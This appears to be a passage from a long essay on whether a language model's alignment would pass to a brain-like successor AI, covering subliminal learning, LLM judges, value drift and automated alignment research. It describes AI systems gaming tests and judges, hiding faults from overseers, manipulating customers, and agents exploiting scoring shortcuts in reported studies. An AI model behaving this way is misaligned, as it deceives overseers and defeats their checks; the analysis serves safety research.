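Neither paper's central calculation describes such a change of method. Chan and colleagues list "novel paradigms in AI" among the software advances that could drive an explosion, but the values of r they use come from past research. A new learning method could have quite different returns, because many easy improvements remain or because nobody knows how to do the engineering. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which grows continuously in their basic model, and the model has no variable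 for a switch to another kind of learner.

The model by Cunningham and colleagues helps explain how a switch might come about. AI is better at some parts of research than others, so they expect growth spurts that end when the parts it can't improve limit further progress. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and even if that part cost nothing, the gain would be twofold. They suspect that AI will help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing architectures.

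A new learning method is even harder to check, so language-model systems could speed through the easy parts of AI research and then slow down for lack of a better method. A successor that arrived during this slowdown would overtake them sooner than one that arrived while they were advancing quickly.

For example, progress in both systems can be measured in years of language-model progress at today's pace. A successor that starts three such years behind and gains five per calendar year would catch up with a predecessor improving at today's pace in 3/(5 − 1) years, or nine months. If the predecessor improved at four times today's pace, catching up would take three years, and at five times today's pace, the successor would never catch up. These rates are invented, and they could change before the successor catches up, because the company that owns the predecessor could move its automated researchers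 from language models to the successor.

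## Which parts of a language model's alignment could pass to its successor

A successor that overtook everything else within months would leave developers little time to teach it good behaviour from scratch. It would help if some of its predecessor's good behaviour carried over to it. Whether that can happen depends on what produces the behaviour.

### Where a language model's good behaviour comes from

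One common answer is persona selection. Pretraining teaches a network to continue text in the voices of many characters, and later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares the network to a betting market in which each trader bets on one way for the text to continue. By the end of pretraining, the traders who bet on gibberish have lost their money, and those who still have some bet on things a person might write, such as "Of course!" or a grumpy refusal. Fairly little feedback training goes a long way because it only has to move money from traders who bet on grumpy refusals to those who bet on helpful replies. The essay nevertheless expresses doubt that personas will keep a superintelligence safe.

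Byrnes accepts something like this for current models. In *Foom & Doom 2* he asks why a system produces a word that forms part of a skilful plan, since random output would almost never do so. For a language model, he says the answer is 99% "because a person would have written that in a similar situation". He illustrates this with invented figures for a difficult proof. A network with random weights might write the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, and a pretrained one with probability 0.1%. Feedback training raises this to 1%, and adding reinforcement learning raises it to 30%. On these figures, pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times, feedback training 3 times and reinforcement learning 5 times. Pretraining therefore accounts for 95% of the doublings, which is close to his 99%. But most of its 156 doublings presumably come from learning to write intelligible mathematics at all, which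 has little to do with motives.

He claims that motives come with the ability. A pretrained network picks up human desires and habits because they shaped the text it learned to continue. People, by contrast, imitate each other because they want to. Someone who sees a friend she admires take up skateboarding may try it too, but she is less likely to try it after seeing someone she despises do it.

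A brain-like learner wouldn't pick up motives just by observing people. Byrnes gives the example of a man named Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes and that nobody minds, but it won't want to join the queue unless it already likes ice cream. Most people would also feel something about Ahmed, perhaps sympathy if he looked sad, but Byrnes attributes this to social drives that evolution built into the human reward function. A learner without those drives could learn that people are kind without wanting to be kind itself.

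### Whether reinforcement-trained models already test this

Developers now train language models with a lot of reinforcement learning, so if training on reward produced ruthless systems, one might expect current agents to show signs of it. In February 2026, an interviewer who shares much of Byrnes's pessimism told Byrnes that coding agents had slightly changed his own view, because they work on a long job, stop, and wait for the next instruction. He had expected that even asking an agent for a cup of coffee might lead it to pursue that goal dangerously. A more optimistic researcher expects that developers can train agents to pursue goals as good scientists and founders do, with determination but within limits.

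Byrnes doesn't think these agents test his claim, because he thinks reinforcement learning has contributed little to their abilities. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he cites three papers from 2025 that play down its role. A reader reasonably objected that its share has been growing, so older papers may soon no longer apply, but this doesn't settle the dispute. If reinforcement learning contributes little, the agents' good behavior is mostly evidence about imitation, and is almost no evidence about a successor trained by reward. If it contributes a lot, the agents are a better test, but the results so far are mixed.

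An example shows why Byrnes expects bad results. Suppose 60 of a pretrained model's 100 responses are nice and would stay nice, one is nice but would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and 39 are rude or incoherent. Feedback training removes the 39, but it can't separate the other two kinds because they look the same, so the ratio stays at 60 to 1. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success by whatever means, which he expects to favour the treacherous kind. He points to users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. Some of that cheating came from faulty tasks on which cheating worked, and developers can fix those. He doesn't know whether they could ever get the competence that reinforcement learning brings without any of the bad behaviour.

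*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that a model's drift from the language it learned from people has an upper limit when it trains on examples, but no limit when it trains by reinforcement on checkable tasks. Developers can't restrict this drift without restricting the reward the model can expect to earn. In the experiments, reinforcement caused more drift than training on examples when the task was new to the model. On a familiar task, reinforcement can simply make existing behaviour more frequent.

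The study measures language, not values, and a model with good values could still write strangely. Strange writing also makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, but that is a separate problem. Still, the study suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Reinforcement may largely preserve imitated behavior when the task resembles human work and replace it when the task does not. Discovering a new paradigm is a highly unfamiliar task, so a predecessor trained hard for it might already have lost some of the human character its developers hoped to pass on.

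### Copying the weights

Copying the weights that produce the good behaviour would be the most direct way to pass it on, but it would only work if the successor had matching parts. Each weight has a particular place in the model, where it multiplies one signal and adds the result to another.

This applies to the results of alignment training too. Developers often fine-tune a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

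W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a matrix of original weights, B and A are much thinner matrices that training adjusts, r is their shared dimension, or rank, and α sets the size of the correction. The product BA encodes a change relative to W₀, so it would generally be noise if added to the weights of a different network, even one of the same shape.

A brain-like system that includes a pretrained transformer can reuse its predecessor's weights, and what it inherits depends on which part receives them. If they go into the world model, the system inherits knowledge. It can predict that a considerate person would return a lost wallet, but its planner may treat that prediction only as information, not as a reason to return the wallet. If the weights go into the part that proposes actions to the planner, the system inherits habits, because the first options it considers are those a considerate person would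 consider. Inheritance through the value function would come closest to passing on motives. Most language models don't have a ready-made value function, so developers would have to make one, perhaps by training it to match the predecessor's ratings of many situations.

Further training can also undo alignment training fairly easily. The AI researcher Jack Morris turned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b back into something like a purely pretrained model by training it on a small collection of web text. Even fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. A successor that started from a copy of a model's weights and then learned from large amounts of its own experience would change those weights far more.

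### Text written by the predecessor

Developers already train new models on text that older models wrote. If the new model is also a text predictor, it learns to write as the old one did, including the old model's good behavior. A brain-like learner could learn about honesty from the same text without becoming more honest.

A trait can also pass through text that doesn't mention it, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on about 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats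 more often than it did before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. In simplified form, let both begin with weights θ₀, and let the trait change the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) gives the effect of each weight on each output. A student that takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

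step = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or doesn't move in that direction, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix J is different too, and the gap between the two outputs mostly reflects differences unrelated to the trait. The formula then no longer contains a square, so the overlap could have either sign.

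The original experiments fitted this account, since the trait did not pass between different base models, and later work has mostly agreed. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that could count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy and wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on the same model started at 26.6% and improved after training on those answers, though it stayed far below the teacher. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a similar student whose teacher had no special training. Abilities as well as preferences can therefore pass this way, but apparently only between closely related models.

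*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this in more detail. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the network's internal signals. This vector also changes the numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model, and a student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector. For ten traits, they tested whether a model's own vector helped it predict what another model wrote under the same trait. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. The two models represent a love of cats differently, so the traces it leaves in one model's numbers don't convey the trait to the other.

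In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo reported a partial exception in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained thousands of small student models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, varying what teacher and student had in common. They counted how often a student was more likely to name the animal than any control student was.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
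|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights help a lot but aren't necessary. When the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, but much of that effect came from the probabilities of animal names. After the team removed those names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

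These results give little hope that alignment would pass to a successor built on a completely different paradigm. Even the "different architecture" pairs consist of two transformers that predict text and tokenize it similarly. Every explanation so far assumes that the student trains to match the teacher's output. A system that learns from reward and its own experience doesn't do this, so the mechanism doesn't apply to it.

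Subliminal learning would be an unreliable way to pass on a virtue even where it works. Nief and colleagues found that a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the text introducing the model was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% without that text. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. They also found that the effect vanished when training could change all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did produce it that way in one small model. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may pick up a related trait as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own. When Tang and colleagues stated a preference at the start of a teacher's training documents instead of the end, the teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. A developer who had tested a predecessor for honesty would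 therefore still not know how much honesty its data would pass on.

The same mechanism can transmit hidden faults, so a break between paradigms that blocks good traits also offers some protection from bad ones. For related models, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers a partial check, a method that identifies a trait from the changes in the student's weights without access to the training data. The method compares those changes with directions that represent words in the original model, so it wouldn't work on a successor with no such original model.

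### The predecessor as judge

A language model could also score the successor's behaviour, with the score serving as the reward. This doesn't require the two systems to share any parts. The predecessor passes on its judgement through a long series of scores that shape what the successor comes to value.

Such a judge has an advantage over a simple formula. One older program, trained to avoid losing at Tetris, paused the game forever. A language model would identify this as unintended. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to fail in the same literal way, because its reward function will be computer code. A language-model judge would prevent the obvious failures.

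The difficulty is that the successor will learn whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. Suppose a brain-like learner maintains machines in a factory, and a language model reads its reports and scores them. An honest repair earns 8. A false report that hides a fault earns 10 if the judge believes it and −10 if the judge notices. In tests, the judge notices 95% of false reports, so hiding a fault earns on average

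0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 10 = −9

and honesty looks much the better policy. But suppose that the judge is bad at one kind of fault, a vibration that comes and goes, and believes 95% of false reports about it. For that fault, a false report earns

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9

which beats the 8 for an honest repair. If such faults make up 4% of the test cases, the judge can catch nearly 99% of the other false reports and still average 95%. The test measures the average error, whereas the learner will settle wherever the error pays best. It might even let machines develop the vibration, because hiding it pays more than preventing it.

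Developers already use learned judges to train language models, and the results are mostly good. Byrnes attributes this to how gently they apply them. The training includes a penalty for departing from the pretrained model, and with this penalty the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀ × exp(score/β)

where p₀ is the answer's probability in the pretrained model and β is the strength of the penalty. Imagine that a pretrained model would hide the vibration one time in a thousand and otherwise report it. With β = 1, the extra point for hiding it raises that to about 0.3%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 96%. The pretrained model's human habits do most of the work in the gentle version. A brain-like learner doesn't begin with such habits, and a penalty strong enough to keep it near its starting point would stop it from learning much at all.

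One objection is that when developers optimize a language model too hard against a learned judge, the model starts producing nonsense that the judge scores highly, rather than becoming dangerous. Byrnes answers that this reflects the weakness of current reinforcement learning, and that a learner that could plan well in the real world would find something that worked there.

Developers could also keep retraining the judge as they discover its mistakes, which would help with those mistakes. But penalizing the bad behaviour that the judge notices could teach the successor either to behave well or to avoid being noticed, and Byrnes expects it to learn to avoid being noticed. The judge may also lack the knowledge to see what is wrong. If the successor has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, nobody can assess one of its decisions without understanding much of what it learned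 in those months. A judge with fixed weights will fall behind. Letting the judge learn along with the successor would change the judge too, and Byrnes would trust it less the longer it did the job.

Even an excellent judge scores an action only after it happens. Until then, the planner relies on its value function, which can be wrong about a plan unlike anything the planner has tried. The next reward usually corrects the mistake, but the correction comes too late if the planner has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

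### Written principles

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, a long document about the values it hopes Claude will hold, and other developers have similar documents. A successor of any design could receive these documents intact. They are also the only part of the inheritance whose contents people can read and check directly.

Reading a principle can change what a language model does. Blank and colleagues show how this happens in a very simple case, where a sentence about loving cats shifts the model's internal signals and its answers shift with them. Training has also taught the model to act as the kind of character the text describes. A brain-like system would first turn the same sentence into a belief about what its developers want, and it would need some reason to care about that. Byrnes compares this to psychologists' attempts to teach psychopaths concern for others, which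 by his account mostly taught them to fake empathy better.

Turning the principles into a reward gives the successor a reason to follow them, but the exact form of the reward then matters more than the wording of the principles. Byrnes argues that a strong planner given "it's good if the human is happy" would search for whatever makes happiness most probable, which could include drugging the human by force. A language model could avoid that reading by interpreting the principles case by case, but it would then be acting as a judge and would have a judge's weaknesses.

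Principles would work much better on a successor that already wanted to fit in with people. In humans, the reward function produces that desire, and Byrnes guesses that the relevant part of the genome amounts to dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Whoever designs the successor's reward function would have to find an equivalent. The successor could then learn a lot about how to be good from a well-written constitution, as a child who already cares does from moral education.

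### Why an inheritance may not last

Developers currently do alignment training near the end and then freeze the weights, so little later learning can change its effects. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that continual learning ends this advantage. The successor would keep learning from its own experience after the handoff, which could change whatever it inherited.

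A simple case shows how quickly experience can take over. Suppose a system inherits the value V₀ for telling an awkward truth, but in practice truth-telling always brings a reward R. If each experience closes a fraction α of the gap between the current estimate and the reward, then after n experiences the value is

Vₙ = R + (1 − α)ⁿ(V₀ − R)

With α at 1%, about 37% of the inherited difference remains after 100 experiences and less than 1% after 500. Better starting values delay the change but don't affect the final values.

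However, the formula only applies to things the system actually tries. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, and so never have the experience that would change their minds. An inherited aversion to deceiving people could last in the same way, but it would have to be strong from the start and cover deceptions the predecessor never thought of.

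The essay on continual learning describes three ways a language model's values might change as it keeps learning. One is that its work rewards the wrong things, much as a salesperson can become more manipulative over the years, or a professional who bills by the hour can become less honest about time. For example, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent while it helped a simulated student with homework, and part of its task was to avoid obvious signs that an AI had written the answers. This task rewards concealment, though nobody chose it to make the agent deceptive.

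Reflection could also change a system's values. An agent that wants to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet situations where these conflict, and it may respond by permanently ranking one above the others. People do something similar when they start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians, who judge everything by its effect on total welfare. Some such changes are improvements, and Claude's constitution encourages reflection in the hope that Claude will come to endorse its values as its own. But in a system with lasting memory, a conclusion can persist after the conversation that produced it ends. If many copies share that memory, the conclusion can also spread between them, and values that motivate a copy to influence the others are the most likely to spread.

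Experiments on this are still limited. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models take on topics such as climate change while developers train them on people's preferences. For questions about family and relationships, the probability of a given stance in one Qwen3 model changed by at most 0.25, and the amount and direction depended on the training method. That study covers ordinary training before release, with data that researchers chose. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents changed their behaviour over long interactions even though their weights stayed the same, because each agent kept responding to what the others had written. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which agents that learn from experience diverged substantially after about 1,000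 interactions. The survey treats that number as accurate only to within about a factor of ten, since real experience may vary much more or less than simulated experience.

None of these systems resembles a brain-like learner. They show that values and behaviour can shift under modest pressure, but not how far they would shift in a system that could rebuild its whole way of thinking. Researchers have explored that only through hypothetical scenarios. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests, then over six months learns from security researchers about attacks and refuses less as users push back. In a scenario that Westover and Khandelwal helped to write, developers repeatedly correct agents whose growing memories cause them to drift out of alignment. The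 corrections remove the drift that developers can detect, so a growing share of the remaining drift is undetectable.

Developers could keep up the alignment training for as long as the system learns. The essay on continual learning mentions a proposal to give a model a small amount of character training every day before it goes back to work. This changes the arithmetic. If a fraction s of all experiences pull a value towards the developers' target G, and the rest pull it towards R, the value settles near

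sG + (1 − s)R

instead of at R. Daily training at 5% of the total would leave the system's own rewards with 95% of the influence, which is fine when the two agree and worrying when they don't. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes the general aim as satisfying current preferences while penalising departures from earlier approved behaviour. A heavier penalty preserves more of the old values but also makes it harder to learn new things, much as with language drift.

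Byrnes expects even the inherited part to fade if learning goes on long enough. In his thought experiment, people seal off language models to do research on their own, and the models need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. He argues that the only reliable way to choose is by whether an idea helps achieve goals, so the influence of human text gets diluted until almost nothing is left. One researcher disagrees and thinks existing values can help guide the choice. People set goals that fit their values and notice when success at a goal has harmed something they care about. An AI could check its new habits against its character in the same way.

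This is a plausible account of people, who stay recognisably decent through decades of learning. But Byrnes thinks they stay decent because their reward function keeps making kindness feel good and disapproval feel bad. If he is right, good initial values will fade unless the reward function keeps supporting them. What a successor inherits from a language model would therefore matter much more if it shaped the reward function than if it shaped only the starting weights.

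### What a hybrid could keep

In a full replacement, the predecessor would influence the successor's goals only through its judging, so the transfer of alignment would depend almost entirely on how well the reward remains reliable.

A hybrid could keep much more of the language model's alignment, depending on which part makes the decisions. If the language model decides what to do and calls on a brain-like learner for particular problems, such as controlling a robot or predicting a market, the language model's character still governs the system. Developers could freeze the language model and test it much as they do now. But the learner's answers would still influence the language model's decisions, and those answers would be hard to check in the fields where the learner was most useful.

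If the brain-like learner makes the decisions and the language model only supplies words and predictions, the hybrid may be worse than it looks. Suppose the learner's goal is to get a customer to sign a contract. The language model drafts 100 messages, all of which a considerate person might write, and the learner sends the one most likely to get the signature. Each choice amounts to 6.6 doublings of the kind in Byrnes's proof example, so after 24 messages the learner has applied as much selection as pretraining did in that example. The conversation could be thoroughly manipulative without containing an unkind sentence, and people would judge the system by its pleasant manner.

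A language model that could veto the learner's plans would offer more protection than one that only writes the messages. But the learner would gain by learning to describe plans so that the language model approves them, which is the same problem as in the factory example. There is also a commercial reason to remove the veto once the learner is much more capable, because checking every plan with an older, slower system costs money and blocks some profitable plans.

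To find out which kind of hybrid they have, developers could swap the language model for one with the same knowledge but an indifferent character, and run the same tasks. If the system's decisions changed, and not just its tone, the original model's values were affecting those decisions.

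## Language models as alignment researchers for the successor

Even if few of the predecessor's values pass directly to the successor, the predecessor might still work out how to give the successor good values of its own. This research would involve designing reward functions, training small versions of the new system, looking for bad behaviour and tracing its causes. Developers could assign part of their automated workforce to it, so that automation speeds up safety research as well as the discovery of the successor.

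The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up work on AI capabilities and another in which it speeds up work on handling AI safely. He is most frightened by cases where capability research runs on fast, plentiful AI labour while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labour. His earlier essay *AI for AI safety* therefore calls for directing frontier AI labour specifically towards safety.

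### How much of the labour safety would need

Suppose that finishing the successor takes C researcher-years and aligning it takes A. If a developer has L automated researchers and puts a share s of them on alignment, the system is finished after C/((1 − s)L) years and aligned after A/(sL) years. The two dates coincide when

s = A/(A + C)

The formula no longer contains L, so a larger workforce brings both dates forward without changing which comes first. Automation alone therefore does not make safety keep pace.

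If the agents are k times as productive at capability work as at alignment work, kA replaces A in the formula. The table gives the share for some invented values.

| Alignment work compared with finishing the system | Share needed if k = 1 | Share needed if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 83% |
| Three times as much | 75% | 94% |
| Ten times as much | 91% | 98% |

A company in a race would find it hard to put nine-tenths of its researchers on safety. It could instead finish the system and then wait, but only if no rival was about to finish too.

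For part of the work, k could be close to 1. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* points out that many alignment research tasks are ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as debugging code and finding good training data. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 show how well agents do such work when a computer can score the result.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues study a small-scale version of this problem, with a weak language model in place of the people. The weak model, which has half a billion weights, judges which of two chatbot answers is better, and is often wrong. A stronger model with four billion weights has to learn the task from these judgements, without seeing the correct ones. The research problem is to find a training method that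 makes the stronger model much better at the task than the weak one.

The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student that scored 65% would have a PGR of 0.25.

For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem in parallel, each starting from a different, loosely described direction and sharing findings and code with the others. Within five days, or 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

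The difference is very large, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single prediction and see whether the score rose, which reveals the correct answer. Another was to train with many random seeds, keep the model that happened to score best, and build on it. In the programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to have the models judge. The researchers concluded that the agents' methods need testing on completely new data.

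They did some of that testing themselves by moving two of the agents' methods to mathematics and programming tasks, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's guesses without training, which were much worse for code.

The team also tried one of the better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which is within the noise. It uses the large model's own preferences between answers to correct the teacher's mistakes, and those preferences were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the preferences because they only had the model choose A or B without reasoning first. One attempt with one method doesn't rule out that the agents' discoveries can work at commercial scale, but there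 is no example yet of one that does.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with better protection against cheating. It covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer to agree with the user). For each failure, the team picked a small open model, with two to seven billion weights, that had plenty of room for improvement.

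Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train the failure out of the model. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any results, then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agent could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. A separate program scored the trained model, so the agents never saw the test questions.

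Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The program calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero.

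Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions were disqualified, but this check could miss a drop of around 11 points. Instruction-following got worse under all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

For each failure, the team also kept one benchmark secret from the agents. The secret benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, had the model use tools, which the known ones did not. On all ten secret benchmarks, models treated with the agents' top method did better than the untreated model.

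Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to test further. The chosen methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the failure in almost all of the team's open-ended audits, in which another language model invents new situations to provoke the failure. Agents that optimised only one benchmark found nothing that generalised, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

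For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best of the 30 human ideas on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, though, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods and so partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a second attempt might have fixed that. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and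 people refine them. They don't treat the results as a direct comparison between researchers and agents. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid the researchers.

In the experiment from the study that comes closest to a handoff, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable (158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to Sonnet's 156). Sonnet could write training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version of Opus scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 examples. A weaker model can do a good part of the measurable alignment work on a slightly stronger one, at least when both are language models and the stronger one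 has already had some training on alignment-relevant data.

### Whether the fixes would suit another kind of learner

In both studies, the subject is a current language model and a computer can calculate the score. The successor would be a different kind of system, and there would be no such score for it. The different kind of system may be as serious a problem as the missing score.

Many of the agents' methods bring out good behaviour that the model is already capable of. A sycophantic model often gives the right answer but abandons it when the user objects. An agent can fix this by training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed, 74% used the target model's own output as training material. Wen and colleagues describe five methods in detail, and the three best all correct the strong model's teacher using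 what the strong model has already learned.

The 2,400 examples are enough to select a considerate character that pretraining has already produced, but they seem far too few to create one. A brain-like learner that starts from random weights has no such character to select. The other two methods Wen and colleagues describe rely on how confident the teacher is, or on how readily the student learns each example. These might be easier to adapt, but they recovered less of the gap (0.68 and 0.62).

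The agents also relied heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single known approach. When Chen and colleagues left out the literature survey, the best sycophancy score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each version only once. There would be almost no literature on how a new kind of learner goes wrong, so the agents would have to produce it themselves, and they could start only once they had a learner to study.

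### Problems without a score

Nobody can yet score a reward function for a learner that doesn't exist. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats the question of what code would give an AI good motives towards other people as unsolved. Testing a candidate reward function means training a learner with it and waiting until the learner is capable enough for its motives to show in its behaviour. Before that point, the learner may behave well only because it can't think of anything worse. If developers score reward functions by how rarely they produce known kinds of bad behaviour, the search will also favour those whose bad effects nobody has noticed.

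Part of the alignment problem might still have a usable score. Castro and colleagues had a language model write programs that predict how animals choose between rewards. Language model agents could do something similar for social behaviour by proposing possible drives, building them into simulated learners and checking how closely the learners match people or animals when they share, help or take revenge. Different drives could produce the same behaviour in simple situations, and a learner that matched humans perfectly would also have their faults. But the search could rule out some candidates, and it could begin before the successor is available because brains can already be studied.

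Other questions depend on judgement at every stage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and whose results humans judge in systematically flawed ways. An example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much more capable one. Capability research has fewer such tasks, because developers can usually train the model and measure whether it improved.

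The paper sets aside the possibility that the AI does bad work on purpose. Even then, training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Combining the evidence creates another problem. Suppose the odds that a system is safe start out even, and ten papers each double the odds in favour. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 1,024 to 1 and the remaining risk is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and therefore show nothing. The risk is then about

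0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

which is some fifty times higher, although no individual paper contains a mistake in its experiments.

Bowkis and colleagues give the persona-selection theory as an example of such an assumption. It may be right about language models, but it would fail for a successor that doesn't learn by imitation, and every safety argument built on it would fail at the same time. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI aligns the next, in the hope that each step is small enough for the current generation to manage. A change of paradigm would be a large step even if the new system were at first no more capable than the old one.

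### Carlsmith's case for automation

Carlsmith's goal is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He argues that building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without AI help, they could build the MVP first and then finish much faster. This approach might also work where people alone would fail. People wouldn't have to give up control, since they could keep checking the research.

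How hard this is depends on how well people can evaluate the results. In some research the aim is to raise a number, as in the Anthropic studies. Much of alignment research is more like biology or physics, where results need interpreting but further experiments can test the interpretation. People have a good record of judging such work. Carlsmith adds that experiments on AI models run at computer speed and often need less computing power than capability research. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as devising an overall safety strategy, where people can judge an answer only by thinking and arguing about it.

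He proposes automating the experimental research first, then using a great deal of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who couldn't judge the work unaided, can reach those results with the AI's help. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether a debate between two AIs helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark, to estimate how reliable it is on problems that nobody can mark.

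This proposal has an advantage in the handoff that Carlsmith's essay doesn't discuss. Because the string theory test measures a researcher's reliability whatever the research is about, developers could spend years establishing that a language model does honest, careful conceptual work before anyone discovers the successor. After the discovery, they would have little time to do so.

The experimental part of the plan transfers less well to the successor. Carlsmith's examples of good experimental work study language models, and the successor can't be studied this way until some version of it exists. If superintelligence follows within months, all the experiments have to be done in those months. Carlsmith lists lack of time among the most serious ways the plan could fail, and he thinks developers will also need to hold back capability work.

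A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can ultimately check it against facts such as revenue or electricity production, and can recover when it fails. Alignment research can be checked only against human judgement, which may be wrong. If the reader is right, k would stay above 1 however hard people work on alignment research. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He notes that mistakes in capability research usually result in a failed training run, whereas a mistake in a safety case might not leave anyone the chance to try again.

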